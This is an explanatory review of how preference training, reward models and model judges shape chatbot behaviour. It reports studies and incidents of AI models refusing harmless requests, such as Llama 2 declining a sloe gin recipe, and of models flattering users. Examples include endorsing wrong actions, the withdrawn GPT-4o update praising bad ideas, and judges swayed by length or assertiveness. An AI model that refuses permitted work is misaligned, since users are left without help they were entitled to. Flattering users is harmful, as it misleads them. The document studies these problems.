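A positive skew means that a model tends to give too much probability to whichever outcome the question mentions. Cho and Koshiyama describe this as optimism, but the formula treats success and failure identically, so it can't distinguish optimism from pessimism. A model that always gave success 90% and failure 10% would have a skew of zero. GPT-5.4-mini had a skew of 13 because it gave success an average of 57% and failure 56%. This tendency is a form of overconfidence, but the skew doesn't measure calibration, because the situations were invented and have no known outcomes.

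The benchmark is still useful for comparing base models with their chat versions. Skew rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points, and fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points. The fall was an improvement for Qwen3-14B, which went from 16 to almost exactly zero, but not for Qwen3-1.7B, which went from −12 to −21. In the two largest Llama pairs, the researchers couldn't read roughly 40% of the base model's responses, so those results are less certain.

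Chat models have usually gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so this comparison can't separate their effects. But it is evidence against the idea that later training always pushes models toward higher probabilities.

### Hedging and needless refusals

Preference-trained models can also be too cautious. When Hosking and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B Chat how to make sloe gin, it warned that this might be illegal, mentioned toxic ingredients and suggested other options. Command 52B, which was also trained on preference scores but without Llama 2's reinforcement learning, gave a recipe.

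The difference may not be due to RLHF alone, because the researchers had also given Llama 2 its standard instructions, which told it to avoid harmful or illegal content. Raters' general taste is an unlikely cause of needless refusals, since refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall score more than any of the other nine kinds of error that Hosking and colleagues studied. Training that separately rewards safety seems a more likely cause.

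Some preference-trained models also hedge about facts. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant used more weakening phrases than strengthening ones, although six of the nine models clearly used more strengthening ones. The weakening phrases are better evidence against a general rise in confidence than Llama 2's warnings about gin, because an answer can include a safety warning and still express too much confidence that the recipe is right.

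## Does preference training make models flatter their users?

Preference training can make a model more flattering, but it doesn't always. Raters choose the more agreeable of two answers somewhat more often than the other, partly because users are often right. On most prompts in the main test of reward models, answers that corrected a user's mistake scored higher than answers that endorsed it.

### Mistakes, conduct and praise

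A chatbot can flatter a user by agreeing with a false claim, endorsing something the user did, or praising the user's work beyond its merits. The first is the easiest to measure. If a user says Nice is the capital of France, a chatbot that agrees is clearly wrong.

Flattery about a user's conduct is harder to identify, because there is rarely a correct answer to check against. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the term "social sycophancy" for excessive affirmation of users' actions, views or self-image, and point out that it can occur even when the chatbot contradicts the user. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it flatters them by disagreeing.

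Excessive praise is probably what most people mean by flattery, but researchers have measured it less than any other form. To call praise excessive, someone first has to decide how good the praised poem or business plan is.

### What raters choose

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic evidence that raters favor agreement. They found sycophancy in five AI assistants, then looked for its source in existing preference data. According to Shapira and colleagues, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one.

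A preference for agreement is only a problem when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, separated these cases in three datasets of human choices. A language model labeled each claim a user had made as valid, invalid, contested and so on. It also placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. The researchers then calculated

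margin = share of pairs where the winner was more agreeable − share where it was less agreeable

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conversations | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

(The margins are in percentage points, and "moral" includes disputes between people.)

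The two answers were often equally agreeable. When they differed, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. These preferences are slight, but strong optimization could amplify them.

The result need not be flattery, however, because a reward model that can tell true claims from false ones could learn to reward agreement only with the true ones. The positive margin for valid factual claims is what we would want from good raters. The Arena votes on invalid moral claims are more worrying, because voters favored agreement more strongly there than when the user was right.

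Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't adjust these margins for length, tone or general quality, so the agreeable answers may have won for other reasons. The labels also came from a language model, though it matched human judgments on about 92% of 398 test examples. They found the same overall direction when they repeated the analysis with two other models as graders.

### Raters who wrote the prompt

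Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor answers that agree with the user. A rater may think the agreeable answer is kinder, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may share the belief and favor an answer that confirms it. The second reason should matter most when the rater also wrote the prompt, because the belief in it is then usually the rater's own. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that such raters produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters do.

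They didn't test this, but the Meta data hint at an answer. Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, had by far the largest margin for invalid moral claims. In Anthropic's dataset, paid workers chose answers as if they had written the requests, and in Community Alignment, workers from five countries chose answers for a study of diverse values. The Arena margin also grew from 7.8 points when little was at stake for the user to 16.3 when a lot was, while the margin in Anthropic's data shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

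That pattern fits the conjecture, but the three datasets also differ in their instructions, their topics and the models that wrote the answers. Researchers could test the conjecture directly by showing the same pairs of answers to the person who wrote the prompt and to a stranger.

The working conditions of paid raters could matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that prolonged stress changes which answers raters reward. If many raters work under the same strain, collecting more of their choices won't average the effect away. This is still a hypothesis, though the paper includes a plan for testing it.

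### What reward models reward

Shapira and colleagues tested reward models with questions that included a user's mistaken belief. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In another kind of prompt, the user replies to the chatbot's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that supported the user's belief and 64 that stuck to the facts. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. The answers that supported the user's belief had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

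On the other 60–70% of prompts, correction scored higher, so weak optimization pressure would make the model less sycophantic there. Still, 30–40% is a lot for questions that mostly have a correct answer. A few have no correct answer, such as one that asks for the chatbot's favorite color and suggests blue, and agreeing with that suggestion does no harm.

The researchers then checked whether the difference in scores predicted how selection would change sycophancy. They divided the prompts into those where agreement had scored higher and those where correction had, and ran best-of-N with a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second. This is good evidence that the reward, rather than a quirk of the language model, determines whether sycophancy rises or falls.

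The instructions for writing agreeable answers may also have made the answers warmer or more assertive, and reward models may give higher scores to answers with those qualities, whether or not they agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues didn't control for tone or length. The reward models were also small, and companies often use much larger ones.

### More correction on most prompts, more flattery overall

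Shapira and colleagues also compared a public model trained only with supervised fine-tuning to a version that was then trained with RLHF. The RLHF version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. The three reward models they tested favored correction on most prompts, but the RLHF version may have learned from a reward model that favored agreement more often.

Even with the same reward model, though, training can increase sycophancy overall when the reward model favors correction on most prompts, because training has little effect on a habit that nearly all answers already have or lack. Suppose the reward model favors correction on 65 of 100 prompts, and the model being trained already corrects the user 95% of the time on those. Training can remove at most about three sycophantic answers there. If the model corrects the user half the time on the other 35, training can add as many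 as 17.

Evidence comparing models before and after preference training is less complete for sycophancy than for length. Shapira and colleagues write that sycophancy often becomes more pronounced after this training, but that most of the evidence is observational and doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. Preference judging isn't the only possible cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

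### A judge with a faulty rubric

In a more controlled experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a developer could accidentally encourage sycophancy by asking a model judge to reward something that sounds good. From about 3,600 values that come up in conversations with AI, they picked 20 that seemed likely to cause trouble, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then asked Claude Opus to write a scoring rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy.

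Some of the rubrics came close to requiring flattery. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong," and the supportiveness rubric penalized answers that challenged the user's position.

For each value, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with the rubric and another with a rubric that favored the opposite value. For comparison, they trained a further copy using a judge with no such value. They then gave every copy the same messages containing doubtful claims and counted how often it failed to challenge a claim when it should have.

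| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Favors the value | 39.9% |
| Neutral | 37.9% |
| Favors the opposite | 36.9% |

For all 20 values, the copy trained to favor the value was more sycophantic than the other copy. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at six points. The average difference grew with training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, with no sign of leveling off.

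Because only the rubric differed within each pair, this is strong evidence that a judge's instructions can make a model more sycophantic. But the faulty rubrics added only about two points compared with the neutral judge, and the researchers had chosen the values to produce an effect. When they picked 20 values at random, some made the model more sycophantic and others less. They used one small language model, so their result is a poor guide to the size of the effect in commercial chatbots.

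### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of flattery in a commercial chatbot followed an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and users soon posted examples of the model praising bad ideas and endorsing doubtful decisions. Three days after the release, the company began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI published two explanations. It said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead.

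Shapira and colleagues regard such accounts as consistent with their theory. The episode fits claim (b), since the model became more flattering after OpenAI gave users' approval more weight. But the company changed several things at once and has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the buttons. The episode also wasn't preference judging in the strict sense, because a thumbs-up rates one answer on its own.

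The users who tried the update before its release liked it, at least on average and for a short time, so their approval could not have warned OpenAI of the problem. Crufts had a similar problem until The Kennel Club brought in vets who didn't depend on the judges' opinions.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues compared advice from chatbots with advice from people. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human reply, either a highly rated Reddit comment or a professional columnist's answer. Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others answered the same requests. A language model then judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, explicitly disapproved of it, or did neither.

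The paper's summary states that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported this as a chatbot being 49% more likely than a person to affirm the user. The Decoder reported gaps of 38 to 55 percentage points between the models and the human rate of 39%.

The gap of 49 is in percentage points. A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for each model. Among replies that took an explicit side, people endorsed the user 39% of the time, while the models averaged 87%, with a range of 77% to 94%. The models' average is 48 points higher, more than twice the human rate. The figure of 49 is probably the average of this 48 and the results of two other tests, 51 and 47.

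The counts also show that most replies, whether from a person or a model, took no explicit side. Including those replies considerably changes how the difference looks.

| Share of all replies | People | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly endorsed the user's action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly disapproved | 19% | 3% |
| Did neither | 69% | 72% |

The models endorsed users about twice as often as people did, but the more striking difference is that they told users they were wrong only about a sixth as often. The human replies may be an unusually blunt standard, since Reddit users had voted many of them to the top. One reply in the dataset called the person asking for advice selfish, deluded and close to predatory.

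In the second test, the models judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models cleared them in 51% of cases on average. One poster had left bags of trash hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable."

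This result is weaker than it looks, because random guessing would clear 50% of the posters. To tell flattery from poor judgment, we would need to know how often the same models blamed posters whom the community had cleared.

The third test used statements about harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. Among replies that took a side, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek, with Gemini at 25%. Such large differences suggest that developers' choices matter a great deal. None of the three tests compared a model before and after preference training, so we can't tell from them how much of the flattery came from that training.

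### Do people prefer to hear that they are right?

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed either to defend or to condemn the participant's actions. Afterwards, participants rated their own behavior and the reply on seven-point scales.

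| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.0 | −1.5 |
| Imagined conflict, labeled as human or AI advice | 801 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.0 | −0.5 |

(The changes compare people who got the flattering reply with people who got the critical one.)

People also rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, they trusted the flattering model 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read a flattering reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

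Neither a warmer tone nor telling participants that the advice came from an AI changed how far the replies swayed their view of the conflict, although they trusted the advice less when they thought an AI, rather than a person, had written it. Participants were about equally likely to describe the flattering and critical models as objective or unbiased.

These experiments support claim (a), since people gave higher ratings to answers that took their side. At least the ones with imagined conflicts are also some of the best evidence for claim (c), because the community had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the live chats, no outsider had judged who was right, so some participants may have had good reason to feel justified.

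The main limitation is that nobody got a neutral reply. The researchers told the critical model to treat the user's behavior as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than most honest advice. People may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being flattered, and the criticism may explain part of the difference in how right they felt. Cheng and colleagues explain that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval.

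Two small studies suggest that people don't always rate flattery above a milder response. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), about 50 people discussed an issue with a chatbot that supported their opinion, opposed it or gave a balanced view. Average trust was 5.5 for the balanced chatbot, 5.2 for the supportive one and 4.6 for the opposing one. Only the opposing chatbot's score differed clearly from the others, so the balanced chatbot's slight lead over the supportive one could be chance.

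In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices solved problems with a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and rated the two equally helpful and reliable. Most didn't notice the difference. One participant said the less sycophantic chatbot warned of more mistakes while the other "just validated my ideas", but wondered whether the wording of the prompts had caused this. If users can't spot flattery, they can't rate it lower, even though they may not be choosing it deliberately.

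### Newer models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, but none of the leading models of late 2026. They used 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement with a doubtful claim. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Some Claude models were close to zero, so a model trained with modern methods can flatter users very little, at least in a test like this one.

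The same models became more sycophantic when a one-paragraph profile of the user came just before the message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement.

No training took place between these tests, so an assistant that remembers its users may flatter them more even if its developer never changes the reward. However, the profiles were synthetic and unusually explicit, so a real chatbot's memory may have a weaker effect.

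The users' attitude to disagreement mattered more than the profile. Without a profile, the models failed to challenge doubtful claims in 14% of messages from users who seemed open to correction, and in 34% of messages from users who didn't.

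## Is comparison itself to blame, or would scoring answers singly do the same?

Comparing answers side by side seems to make model judges easier to sway with style, but scoring answers one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because people and reward models still favor confident or flattering answers. It is still uncertain how the format alone affects human raters.

### Features that are hard to judge alone

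Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both, while others saw only one. Read the Sequences gives the average offers:

| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
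| Seen together | $19 | $27 |

Anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. Hsee argues that a feature that is hard to judge alone counts for more when people can compare options. The $4 difference between the dictionaries when each was seen alone could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal as a whole was clear.

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews many similar results. In one study, people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbor. One settlement gave each of them $500, and the other gave them $600 and the neighbor $800. When people compared the two, 75% preferred the unequal settlement, but when they rated them one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher.

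Length may be a feature of this kind. Someone reading a 300-word answer alone has no obvious way to tell whether it should have been longer, but the same answer may look more thorough next to a 200-word one. But accuracy can also be hard to judge from a single answer. If two answers give different dates for the same event, the reader learns that at least one is wrong. The theory therefore doesn't imply that comparison always favors superficial features.

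Judging things one at a time can also cause errors. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dishes valued 24 intact dishes more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) largely replicated Hsee's experiments in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*. A SIPS conference abstract about the replication, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), reports that the errors in separate judgments reappeared in every study, but the evidence that comparison corrects them was weaker.

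### Model judges under both formats

In *The Comparative Trap* (2024), Jeong, Park and colleagues tested model judges on 319 trick pairs and on ordinary pairs from a standard benchmark. In each trick pair, one answer followed the user's instruction and the other looked impressive but didn't. Each judge either compared the two answers directly or scored them separately, with the higher-scoring answer winning. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people.

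| Judge | Trick pairs, scored singly | Trick pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored singly | Ordinary pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo got fewer than half of the trick pairs right when it compared answers, which is worse than guessing. Comparing hurt GPT-4o much less, lowering its accuracy by two percentage points. On ordinary pairs, every judge did better by comparing answers than by scoring them singly. Part of that advantage may come from the scoring method, because judges using whole numbers can easily give two answers the same score. On another set of ordinary pairs, where finer scores made ties unlikely, GPT-4o's advantage from comparing was only four points instead of 17.

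In one trick pair, the user asked for an example of artificial intelligence. The first answer listed many applications, from self-driving cars to automated trading, while the second described one robot vacuum cleaner, as requested. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared them and chose the list for its breadth. When it assessed each answer separately before comparing them, it detected that the list didn't follow the instruction and chose the vacuum cleaner. This two-step method raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on trick pairs from 36% to 54%, but made almost no difference to GPT-4o's.

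Jeong and colleagues read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 accurately described the flaws in the answer the judge then chose.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, studied confidence and flattery more directly. They asked four open models to judge only whether answers followed formatting instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs. Both answers in each pair followed every instruction, but one had a more appealing style. When the judges scored answers from 1 to 7, they gave both the same score in 85–93% of pairs. When the judges compared the two answers, they declared a tie in only 2–7% of pairs, though ties were allowed.

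In another test, Tripathi and colleagues took the answer a judge had rejected, changed its style but not its facts, and checked whether the judge now preferred it.

| Style added to the losing answer | Verdicts reversed, scored singly | Verdicts reversed, compared |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 9% | 36% |
| Wordy and complex | 9% | 35% |
| Flattering | 10% | 35% |

This is the clearest evidence that the format matters, since the same judges evaluated the same answers in both formats. But the "wordy" rewrites were meant to be mainly dense and technical, and the "flattering" ones extremely polite, so the results don't directly show the effect of length alone or of agreeing with a user's mistake. Without a neutral rewrite, we also can't tell how many verdicts would change after any rewording. And an answer's single score can rise without reversing a verdict, so a 9% reversal rate doesn't mean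 that style influenced only 9% of the scores.

Reward models already score each answer singly, but those Leng and colleagues tested gave a higher score to the copy of an answer that stated more confidence. Seven of the 18 judges in Zhou and colleagues' 2026 tests of assertiveness and length also score answers singly, and the biases appeared in both kinds of judge. Comparison could still be the cause, since developers usually train reward models on comparisons. A fairer test would train one reward model on comparisons and another on single scores of the same answers, then measure how much each rewards length, confidence and flattery.

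### Human raters under both formats

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, came close to running this test. They collected individual scores from 1 to 7 and side-by-side choices for the same answers, from both people and GPT-3.5 Turbo. To compare the two formats, they counted the answer with the higher individual score as the winner.

For people, comparing two answers and scoring them singly gave the same result in 41% of 500 pairs. In 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14% they produced opposite winners. Some of this disagreement is ordinary disagreement between raters, who often differ even when they use the same format. When four people compared the same pair, the fourth person's verdict matched that of the other three 63% of the time, with half credit if only one side called a tie.

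On average, the answers that people chose in comparisons were not longer than those they rejected. This is some evidence that comparison doesn't always produce a length bias, although the answers came from one small model and were at most 128 tokens long. The paper is inconsistent about which format favors dense answers. Its abstract describes raters who scored a denser answer higher but preferred accuracy when comparing, while its main text describes a case in which raters preferred the denser answer when comparing.

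Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's single scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared answers side by side, the original model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 34% of the time. Selection raised this to 39% with the reward model trained on single scores and 45% with the one trained on comparisons. When people scored the answers singly, the gains were 5 and 4 points respectively. Comparison may therefore have looked like the better training method partly because people also used it to evaluate the results. The experiment didn't measure whether either method made answers more confident or more flattering.

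More recent human studies have combined the formats without isolating their effects. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), participants first rated revised answers alone and then compared them with the originals, so the material changed along with the format. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), raters saw two answers together but scored each separately from 1 to 5. They were told to expect equal scores and to use the second answer only to keep their scale consistent. Researchers could isolate the effect of format by randomly assigning people to see the same answers singly or in pairs, with the answers differing only in length or confidence.

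### Why a contest has no natural stopping point

Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems and to rate, from 1 to 9, how happy they would be with its sales. Some rated several sales figures, while others saw and rated only one.

| Copies sold | Happiness, figures seen together | Happiness, one figure seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
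| 160 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| 240 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Selling 80 copies was already good news when seen alone, and selling 240 instead added less than a point. The same increase added more than five points when the figures were seen together.

The same thing could happen with answers. A judge might think any answer of at least 260 tokens is thorough enough to deserve 7 out of 7. Scored singly, answers of 260 and 320 tokens would both get a 7, so the extra length wouldn't raise the score. But if the judge had to choose between them, the longer one might look slightly more thorough and win 57% of the time. If a 380-token answer then beat the 320-token one by the same margin, and so on, the reward would keep rising by about 0.005 per token, as it did for the judges without a limit in the earlier example.

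Comparison doesn't always have this effect. A judge who finds 320 tokens too long will choose the shorter answer, which gives the reward a peak. A judge satisfied with both can call a tie, but that helps only if the developer uses the ties. Bansal and colleagues discarded them before training their comparison-based reward model because the training method couldn't use them. Suppose 80 of 100 judges see no difference, 12 choose the longer answer and 8 choose the shorter one. Without the ties, the longer answer wins 60% of the time and the score gap is 0.41. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer gives 52% and a gap of 0.08.

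Peak shift, an effect in animal learning, suggests another way that comparison could push a preference beyond the examples it was learned from. If a pigeon gets food for pecking at a green light but not at a slightly yellower one, it may later peck most at a light that is greener than the one that earned the food. The usual explanation is that the pigeon learns to approach the rewarded color and avoid the other. The avoidance also weakens its response to the rewarded color, so its strongest response shifts to a greener one. Pigeons trained with only the rewarded light tend to peck most at that light.

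By analogy, a show judge who learned what a Pug is from short-muzzled winners and longer-muzzled losers might be most impressed by a muzzle shorter than any winner's. A reward model also learns from winners and losers, but the parallel is only suggestive for now. A pigeon's response eventually falls as the light gets greener, whereas a reward model that gives length a single positive weight keeps raising the score as answers get longer. Researchers could test for peak shift by training a reward model on pairs in which 260-token answers beat 200-token ones, then checking whether its score peaks above 260 tokens. They could train another reward model on single scores of the same answers to see whether comparison had caused the shift.

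### Judges' standards also move

A score of 7 can limit a trait only if a 7 keeps the same meaning. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions didn't change. Voters could choose an answer, call a tie or say that both answers were bad. Within the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

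Choices between the models were much steadier. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when there were far fewer votes and models. According to Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options*, people judging two things together use each as the reference point for the other instead of relying on a general idea of what is normal, which might make comparisons more stable.

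The voters seem to have become harder to please. Chen and colleagues found that the same voters, identified by network address, grew harsher over time, and that people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. Adjusting for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts didn't remove the trend. Seeing a strong model didn't make a voter harsher in the next vote, which suggests that standards rise slowly with experience. But the average quality of models on the site rose almost steadily over the same period, so the study can't prove that better models caused the change.

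If people come to see long answers as normal, an answer that once earned a 7 might later earn a 5 for being too brief. The scale's upper limit would then move with the answers. Chen and colleagues' results show that standards move. But they didn't have the text of the answers, so they couldn't tell whether voters had come to expect greater length, more flattery, more detail, fewer mistakes or something else.

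The stability of comparisons can also hide changes that affect every model. If all models' answers became twice as long, voters could go on choosing between them as before, and the rankings would not show the change. Repeatedly judging a fixed set of old answers would help detect it. Chen and colleagues showed that unchanged models can serve a similar purpose. On average, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.4 points a month for the models they examined, but by only 0.2 after they subtracted the trend among all the other unchanged models. A breed club could likewise ask judges to assess photographs of champions from decades ago alongside this year's dogs.

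### What single scores reward

Judges can reward flattery without comparing answers. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments each read only one reply to an imagined conflict, and they still rated flattering replies higher than critical ones. The thumbs-up ratings that contributed to the withdrawn GPT-4o update were also judgments of single answers.

Being able to compare assistants doesn't always put people off flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose which one they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the flattering one 55% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The people who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.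 Unlike Cheng and colleagues' experiments, this one included a neutral option, so a dislike of harsh criticism can't fully explain the result.

Single scores can also hide factual errors. When Hosking and colleagues modeled raters' overall scores, factual errors had much less weight than some other faults. The researchers also tested whether raters could judge different qualities independently by showing them answers written for a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant, but just as factual and detailed as before. The raters still had trouble separating those qualities from their overall impression.

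Single scores also tend to crowd near the top of the scale. In Bansal and colleagues' data, about 80% of answers scored above the midpoint, and people gave many of them a perfect 7. This crowding helps prevent escalation if the extra length adds nothing, but it also hides real differences between good answers. Newer model judges still produce many equal scores. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 gave two systems' answers the same total on 19 of 120 health questions, GPT-6 Sol on 17 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 46.

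Even if every judge scores answers singly, training can reintroduce comparison. A reward model trained on those scores might predict 6.91 for one answer and 6.93 for another, though a person would give both a 7. Best-of-N sampling would always pick the second, even if its higher score came only from the model's slight bias toward length. To preserve the judges' limit, the developer would have to treat all scores above some level as equal.

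### Grades and places at dog shows

Dog shows in much of continental Europe combine single scoring with comparison. Under the rules of the Fédération Cynologique Internationale, a federation of kennel clubs, a judge grades each dog against the breed standard, with "excellent" as the top grade, and then ranks the best dogs. British and American judges mainly rank the dogs, though they can withhold an award if no dog deserves it.

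With grades, a judge can rate several dogs excellent without deciding which has the shortest muzzle. The judge can also give a low grade to the best dog in a poor class. But only one dog can come first, so if eight of ten Pugs are excellent, the judge still needs some difference between them to choose a winner. Grading is likely to reduce exaggeration only if judges refuse high grades to extreme dogs, or if breeders care more about the grade than the placing.

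Researchers could test whether grading dogs singly affects exaggeration by measuring dogs of the same breed in countries where show judges give grades and in countries where they don't. They would have to account for differences in breeding rules, sires with puppies in several countries, and dogs that compete abroad, such as the Bulldog from Spain that won at Crufts in Britain.

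## Have leaderboards and successive releases carried the traits further?

Companies compete for places on public leaderboards, which gives them a reason to build models that voters like. At least one company entered a version of its model that was far wordier and more enthusiastic than the one it released. Across successive releases, answers to open-ended prompts have grown longer, but needless length and flattery have risen in some releases and fallen in others.

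### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let some companies test several versions of a new model privately and publish only the score they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic labs.

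Publishing only the highest score exploits luck, because votes are noisy. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Luck doesn't favor any particular trait, but voters' tastes do. Suppose a company builds many versions of a model whose answers average 200 tokens, and the averages of the individual versions vary with a standard deviation of 20 tokens. If voters reward length at 0.005 per token, as in the earlier example, 20 tokens are worth 0.1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, or about 17 points on Arena's. Suppose also that the versions' quality varies by 17 points, independently of length, and that luck adds a standard deviation of 11 points, roughly as it did for the Aya models. The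 total standard deviation is then

√(17² + 17² + 11²) = 26.4 points

The best of 27 draws from a bell curve averages 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version should score 53 points more than the company's average version. Each source of variation contributes to this gain in proportion to its variance. Length therefore contributes 2.0 × 17² / 26.4 = 22 points, which corresponds to 26 extra tokens.

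| Versions tested | Expected gain in score | From quality | From length | From luck | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 41 | 17 | 17 | 7 | 20 |
| 27 | 53 | 22 | 22 | 9 | 26 |

The winning version's luck disappears as new votes come in, but its extra length stays. If the next release starts from that version and goes through the same selection, it gains another 26 tokens, and this can continue as long as voters reward length. A breeder who shows only the most promising puppy of each litter makes a similar selection before any judge sees a dog.

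Singh and colleagues report two conflicting results from their own simulation: a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. The example above uses invented spreads, so it can't show which result is right.

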